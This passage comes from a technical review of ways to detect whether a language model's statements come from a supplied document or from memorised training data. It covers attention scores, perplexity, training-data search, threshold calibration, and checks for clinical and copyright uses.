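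The same argument weakens the method's good results on WikiMIA. Das and colleagues describe WikiMIA as suitable for models trained between its two cut-off dates. Yu and colleagues give the later date as February 2018, not January 2023, but whichever date is right, models released in 2024 could have been trained on many of the newer passages. If they were, the AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 must reflect some other difference between older and newer text. One possibility is that older passages have had more time to spread across the web, so they appeared more often in the training data. The method would then be detecting a real effect of memory, but not the difference between seen and unseen text that the labels are meant to mark. Matching the passages by topic, as Yu and colleagues did, does not rule out differences in date or number of copies.

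The method scored well where the groups differed in date and at chance where they did not. A method that detected dates would produce this result, but one that detected membership would also fail on MIMIR if the labels were wrong. Running the method on Pythia, which did train on the Pile, would help decide between these explanations.

### Sample sizes, false alarms and old models

Many of these figures are based on few passages. The main test of Computational Reality Monitoring used 125 older and 125 newer passages per model, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would allow only one false alarm. The results for single layers came from 50 passages. The best layers had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.90, but the worst had 0.26 to 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues suggest that one of these low values may show the model actively suppressing information. A simpler explanation is that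 AUCs measured on 25 passages per group are unstable, which also makes the choice of best layer uncertain.

Yu and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98 for a version that learns the direction in which it measures the hidden states from 100 labelled passages. Those 100 are among the 250 passages they also test it on. Each hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a direction that separates 100 passages is easy to find even if the labels are random. The shuffled-label check would not reveal this problem, because they shuffled the labels only after calculating the features. The AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 are less affected, because they chose those directions without labels.

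AUC alone can also mislead about how useful a detector is. AttenMIA has almost the same AUC on Hacker News as on general web pages, but it detects three times as many training texts on Hacker News at a 1% false-alarm rate. On mathematics exercises, an older method called ReCaLL had an AUC of only 0.51 and still detected 22% of the training texts. This can happen when a detector scores a small group of training texts clearly above the unseen ones and ranks the rest badly, but it can also happen by chance in a small test set. The test sets usually contain equal numbers of training and unseen texts. In ordinary use, recited passages are probably much rarer, so a larger share of the flags would be false (see "Setting a threshold, flagging passages and checking them").

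Most of the tests used models that are now old and small. The membership and completion results come mainly from Pythia, GPT-Neo, OPT and early LLaMA models, partly because researchers can inspect their weights and, for some of them, their training data. Duan and colleagues found that membership became slightly easier to detect as models grew and clearly easier when a model saw the same data several times, but generally harder as a model trained on more data. Current models are larger and have seen much more text, and their developers rarely disclose how often they repeated it, so it is hard to predict how the results would carry over to them.

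### A test that would settle the matter

For a decisive test, researchers need a model with training data they can inspect, and they need to assign texts to that data at random. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile or DataComp-LM, a project that trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on random samples of web text. If the developers filtered a sample before training, the unseen texts must go through the same filter.

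Random assignment reliably labels which texts a model was trained on, but it does not show what the model remembers or which source it uses. Planted documents could show both. Researchers would write several thousand short reports about invented places, such as the clinic in Lindal, so that no other copies exist. They would then train two models on the same data, adding half of the reports to one training set and the other half to the other. Each report would be a training text for one model and new to the other, so differences in wording could not help a detector.

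The researchers would next ask each model about the reports without supplying them, to find out which facts it had retained. They would then give it documents to summarise, with some of the facts present, missing or changed.

| Fact in the model's memory | Fact in the supplied document | Source if the model states the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Memory |
| No | Yes | Document |
| Yes | Yes, with a different value | The value shows which |
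| Yes | Yes, with the same value | Either or both |
| No | No | A guess |

Cases where memory and the document agree are the most common in practice and the hardest to label. Differences in wording could help. If the training version has "four hundred and twelve children" and the supplied version has "412 children", the form of the number in the answer would suggest which one the model used. Models sometimes change the form of a number, but researchers could measure how often they do this when only one source is available.

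A detector would have to work on reports it was not trained on, and do better than simply measuring the change in probability when the document is removed. Estimating detection at a 1% false-alarm rate would require at least 1,000 statements known to come from the document, and even then the estimate would be based on about ten false alarms.

Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Huang and colleagues added passages to one model's training data and compared it with an otherwise identical model. Brink and colleagues created examples with only one possible source, but did not control what the models had seen in training. Trinh and colleagues came closer to the full test by mixing familiar and new documents in the prompt. However, they labelled whole documents, so the experiment did not show which source the model had used for each statement.

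## Setting a threshold, flagging passages and checking them

No published test shows how often a low attention score means recall in ordinary use. Such a score can justify a closer look, but not a conclusion. A flag is a mark that sends a passage for checking, and a sensible procedure for placing flags starts with the cheapest steps:

1. Score each sentence of the answer by the attention that the chosen heads give to the document, and pick out the low scorers.
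2. Run the model over those answers again without the document, and measure how much the probability of each low-scoring sentence changes.
3. Discard stock phrases.
4. Compare the remaining sentences with the document and, if the purpose calls for it, search the training data or the web.

The table applies this to a summary of the vaccination report. The scores are invented, and the thresholds are 0.10 for attention and 2 for context sensitivity.

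| Sentence | Attention to the report | Context sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindal vaccinated 412 children | 0.31 | Not measured | Passes |
| The clinic opened in a former school | 0.09 | 11.2 | Passes after the rerun |
| The main results are as follows | 0.07 | 0.4 | Discarded as a stock phrase |
| Smallpox ended in 1980 | 0.08 | 0.91 | Flagged |

### Scoring, rerunning and discarding

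A sentence is a convenient unit because a reader can check it on its own, but averaging over its words can hide the one that matters. The program can instead score each number and name separately, give the sentence the lowest of these scores, and highlight the word with that score. The highlight is only a hint, because when Abbas and colleagues scored every number in an answer by the effect of removing the context, the disputed number ranked first in 51% of answers, against 26% by chance. Sentences with many numbers also have more chances of a low score, so the program will falsely flag them more often.

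Many document tools tell the model to answer only from the supplied text. If this instruction stays in place during the rerun, sentences from memory may look dependent on the document. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with this instruction and three irrelevant passages declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. A neutral instruction in both conditions is better, though it requires one more pass.

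Screening by attention saves less computing than one might expect, because one rerun without the document scores every sentence in an answer. Suppose each answer has ten sentences and the screen selects 11.4% of sentences at random. About 70% of answers then contain at least one selected sentence and need the rerun. The rerun is also short, since it covers only the question and the answer. If the software can return token probabilities, it may be simpler to rerun every answer and use attention only to show readers where to look in the document. Screening makes more sense when flags have to appear immediately.

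Step 3 should remove phrases that contain nothing to check, such as "The main results are as follows". Removing all common wording would also remove famous facts, which appear on many web pages, and much of the text that models reproduce most readily. In a clinical note, "no known allergies" is a stock phrase but also a medical claim. A model could reproduce it from its training data when nobody had mentioned allergies, so the filter must keep it for checking.

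### Choosing the threshold

The threshold has to come from sentences whose source is known. Abbas and colleagues tried to avoid using labels by fitting two overlapping groups to the scores, but greatly overestimated the share of answers from memory. Even with 150 labelled cases, the estimate was off by about four percentage points, a large error when the true share may be below ten percent.

One option is to review a fixed share of the text, starting with the highest scores. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked answers from RAGTruth using only the wording of the question, the document and the answer. Among the 10% of answers with the highest risk scores, 75% contained unsupported statements, compared with 35% of all answers and 14% of the lowest-scoring half. A fixed workload is easy to plan for, but it can waste effort when recalled text is rare. If reviewers read 1,000 of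 10,000 sentences and only 200 of the 10,000 are recalled, at most 20% of the flags can be right.

Another option is to limit false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) does this for false statements, using a calibration set of clean examples. For attention, a program could use 999 sentences known to come from their documents and flag a new sentence only if at most nine of the 999 scored as low or lower, which keeps false alarms to about 1%. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) controls the detection rate instead, using a calibration set of hallucinated examples. With 99 sentences known to be recalled, a threshold at the 80th lowest score would catch at least 80% of new recalled sentences on average. Both guarantees assume that new sentences resemble those in the calibration set.

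Limiting false alarms seems more practical here, because sentences known to come from a document are easier to collect. Reports written after the model's training, about previously unpublished matters, can supply them. These sentences are probably too easy to classify, though, because many false alarms in ordinary use will involve facts that the model knows and the document also contains. Nobody can reliably label the source of those facts, so calibration has to omit them, and the true false-alarm rate is likely to be higher than the calibrated one.

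*HALT-RAG* (2025) picks the threshold with the best F1 score among those that reach a minimum precision, the share of flags that are right. The measured precision can be misleading if the calibration set has too many positive cases. A detector that catches 80% of recalled sentences with 10% false alarms has a precision of 89% when half the sentences are recalled, but only 14% when 2% are recalled.

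*HALT-RAG* arrived at thresholds of 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for answers and 0.421 for dialogue. In tests of models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that the rate of hallucination varied 37-fold between three subject areas. Three of the six detection methods scored correct answers as more suspicious than incorrect ones, so it is worth checking the direction of a score before setting a threshold on it.

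The RAGScope tests show that a trained detector can transfer badly to new material. A classifier trained on all six sources in a benchmark had an AUC of 0.88. When Liu and colleagues held out one source at a time, the average AUC on the held-out source was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Training only on 50 labelled examples from the new source gave 0.67, and training on 200 gave 0.69. Counting the answer words missing from the document gave 0.64 with no training. These figures are for a detector of unsupported statements that reads only text, but Lookback Lens also lost accuracy on new tasks. A team should therefore expect to label at least a few dozen of its own examples for each model and task.

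### How many flags are right

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model writes 10,000 sentences, of which 200 are recalled.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled sentences caught | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| True flags | 160 | 80 |
| False flags | 980 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 45% |
| Recalled sentences missed | 40 | 120 |

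Most flags are wrong under either threshold, because only 200 of the 10,000 sentences are recalled and any of the other 9,800 can cause a false alarm. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common recall is. Abbas and colleagues measured recall rates from 1.2% to 15.7% for numerical facts in edited documents. With the loose threshold, 9% of flags would be right at the lowest of those rates and 60% at the highest.

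Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on the cost of a missed recall compared with that of a false flag. Abbas and colleagues call this ratio $c$. A true flag saves $c$ and a false one costs 1, so flagging pays if

$$\text{precision}>\frac{1}{1+c}$$

In the example, using the loose threshold is better than flagging nothing if a miss is more than 6.1 times as bad as a false flag. For the strict threshold, the ratio is 1.2. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 80 more recalled sentences but adds 882 false flags, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false flag. This may well be true for a sentence that gives a drug dose, but it is unlikely for a background sentence in a newsletter.

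Abbas and colleagues applied this test to their own detector, which measures the effect of removing the context. Its precision did not exceed 0.45 on any of six models, so flagging did more harm than good when misses and false alarms were weighted equally. When a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for the largest Qwen model, by 3% and 7% for two others, and not at all for the remaining three. They concluded that the detector was not accurate enough to act on. They did not test attention, but attention scores only approximate the effect of removing the context, so they are unlikely to do better.

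Some errors leave visible signs.

| What the user notices | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flags cluster near the start of answers | The lookback ratio changes with the length of the answer | Separate thresholds by length |
| Headings and transitions fill the list | A weak filter for stock phrases | Keep only sentences that make a claim |
| Almost no low scorer survives the rerun | The model still has the instruction to use only the document | A neutral instruction in both runs |
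| Most flagged facts are in the document | The model knows those facts too | A stricter threshold, or acceptance of the extra checks |
| The number of flags jumps after a model update | The threshold belongs to the old model | New calibration |

Missed recall leaves no such sign. With the loose threshold, 40 of the 8,860 unflagged sentences are recalled, and a random sample of 200 would contain none of them about 40% of the time. Running edited documents through a test copy of the system is more informative. If a document's year has been changed but the summary gives the original year and gets no flag, the detector has missed a case.

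### Low perplexity and text matching as triggers

Perplexity, like attention, takes little compute to measure and can be used to flag passages for checking. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a run of very probable tokens has low perplexity. Recited passages usually have low perplexity, but so does much other text. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had Pythia-6.9B continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They looked for six-token stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9, then searched the training data for each stretch.

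They report that 30% to 60% of these stretches matched nothing. Their table gives a wider range, from 33% for drugs to 75% for nuclear physics, and 59% overall. Only about 20% matched between one and 49 times, few enough for a person to review the sources. The search engine may have missed some real matches because it split text into tokens differently from the model. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that much predictable text is not memorised.

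Direct matching means searching for the output's wording in the training data, or in a large copy of the web if the training data is secret. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this for responses to ordinary requests, such as those for letters, tutorials and reviews. Between 7% and 15% of the text from the main models they tested, all released in 2024, belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. The average was over 27% for encyclopedia-style articles and much lower for stories. Real conversations from two public collections gave similar rates.

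These rates do not mean that models recited 15% of their output, because fifty characters are only about 13 to 17 tokens and many of the matches were phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Some of the overlap comes from memory, since news articles about events before a model's training cut-off overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events. Models' texts also overlapped more than stories or explanations that people wrote for the same prompts. But only about 2.5% of texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

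Long matches are rare in other tests too. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave everyday sentences to three open models and searched the models' full training data for matches to the continuations. Between 0.4% and 0.9% of the continuations contained a match of at least 50 tokens. In a similar audit of a model with under 2 billion parameters, *Mimir* (2026) reports two such matches from 1,000 ordinary prompts. Neither study tested summaries of supplied documents, so the 2% in the worked example is still a guess.

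The next table shows how each trigger should respond to three kinds of text. The expected responses for attention are based on how the score works, not on a direct test.

| Trigger | Requires | Text copied from the document | Recited training passage | Remembered fact in new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low attention to the document | The model's attention weights | Usually no flag | Flag, unless the document contains the cue | Often a flag |
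| Low perplexity | Token probabilities | Flag | Flag | Sometimes a flag |
| Match with training text | A searchable copy of the data | Flag if the document is also in the data | Flag if the wording is exact | No flag |

Attention can be used to tell whether the model copied a passage from the supplied document or recalled it from memory. A text search can do this only if it also accounts for overlap with the prompt. Aerni and colleagues subtracted that overlap before counting a match, and a program that handles supplied documents needs to do the same. Where the training data is available, matching is still the better trigger for flagging word-for-word recitation, because a long match is direct evidence that the passage is in that data. Low perplexity is best used as a supplement to attention, because a sentence with low attention to the document is a stronger candidate for recall if it also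 has a high probability without the document.

### Searching for the source

A flagged passage should first be compared with the supplied document, and a plain search for the number or name works surprisingly well. Abbas and colleagues tested four entailment models, which judge whether one text supports another, on answers to edited documents. None could reliably distinguish answers that came from memory from the others. In a test on one model, the cited passage never contained the remembered number, yet the checker gave those answers a higher average support score than the others (0.33 against 0.21). A search for the exact number would have caught all of these cases. It would also raise false alarms when the model writes "412" for "four hundred and twelve" or adds two figures together, so a person has to check the answers that fail the search.

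If the training data is open, a program can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares a response from one of the OLMo models with all of the model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the data, then keeps those with the lowest product of word frequencies, which favours long and unusual wording. Five words that each make up 1% of all text have a product of $10^{-10}$, while three words that each occur once in a million have a product of $10^{-18}$, so the tool would keep the three rare words over the five common ones. For each stretch it retrieves up to ten documents, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation. Processing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

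The speed comes from infini-gram, a search engine that stores every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase are then next to each other, and the program can find them in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the list. If the full phrase is missing, the entries next to where it would be show how much of its beginning does occur. Barmina and colleagues needed 52 terabytes of storage and 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to index the data for OLMo 3.

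*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text, but this makes searches slower. Its public site covers 46 terabytes, including the Pile and three web crawls from 2025. It can count the occurrences of a short phrase in under half a second and of a 1,000-character passage in 8 to 25 seconds. It searches characters instead of tokens, which avoids the mismatch in the study of low-perplexity text. For a closed model, such a collection can stand in for the secret training data, but a match then shows only that the text was available online, not that the developer used it.

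Search results need careful reading even when the data is complete. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace's matches are not evidence of what caused an output and do not show that it is true. Short matches also happen by chance. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, sentences that were not in the training data still shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and up to 49 in one case. Exact search also misses altered copies. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often failed to rank the right source first for longer pieces of code with renamed variables. If a model restates a memorised fact in a new sentence, there may be no exact match.

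An ordinary web search is less suited to finding a passage's source because its results change daily and may be newer than the model. It is more useful for checking whether a statement is true.

### Responding to a flag

Some texts must be based only on specific source documents. A clinical note should contain what the patient and doctor said, and an answer about an insurance claim should follow the customer's own policy. A statement can stay if the source documents contain it, whatever its origin. Otherwise, the writer should delete it or confirm it with someone who knows, even if it is true in general. For example, "The patient should avoid alcohol with this drug" may be sound advice, but it does not belong in a record of a consultation where nobody said it.

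O'Neill and colleagues built their attention tool for this kind of work. Some of their customers have added its links to doctors' note-writing software. The links can speed up a doctor's check, but the doctor still has to read the linked part of the transcript. The company also describes insurance as a use, and its quality-assurance customers use the links to look for statements without a source. To flag unsupported passages automatically, the company built a separate classifier that reads the residual stream instead of attention.

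Low attention is a poor first filter for copyright problems, because the document may contain the cue that prompts the model to recite a passage. It is safer to run a text search on everything intended for publication and examine the long, distinctive matches. In several studies, the long matches were mainly licences, templates and routine code, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found many licences among the texts that a small OLMo model could complete. These matter more to a software company than to someone writing a summary. A writer who finds a real match can quote it with attribution, seek permission or rewrite it. Aerni and colleagues found that asking for original wording cut the overlap for Llama 3.1 from about 16% to 6%, but matching strings of 600 to 700 characters still appeared occasionally.

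Text matching does not cover the whole legal risk. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) note in *COPYBENCH* that US courts also consider copied plots and characters. They asked models to write original stories from openings based on well-known novels. Llama 3 70B reproduced more than five of a novel's main events in 6.9% of its stories, and a decoding method that blocked word-for-word copying did not reduce this overlap. A person who knows the novel may recognise such a story even when a text search finds no match. The paper also notes that facts generally have no copyright protection, so the bare statement that smallpox ended in 1980 needs no copyright check.

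Users should check a possibly outdated fact against a current source. Suppose a user supplies this year's staff list and the model names last year's director. If the list names the successor, checking the answer against it is enough. If the list omits the post, the user should look for a recent, dated page from the organisation. Searching the training data would be counterproductive, because it may return dozens of old pages that all give the former director's name.
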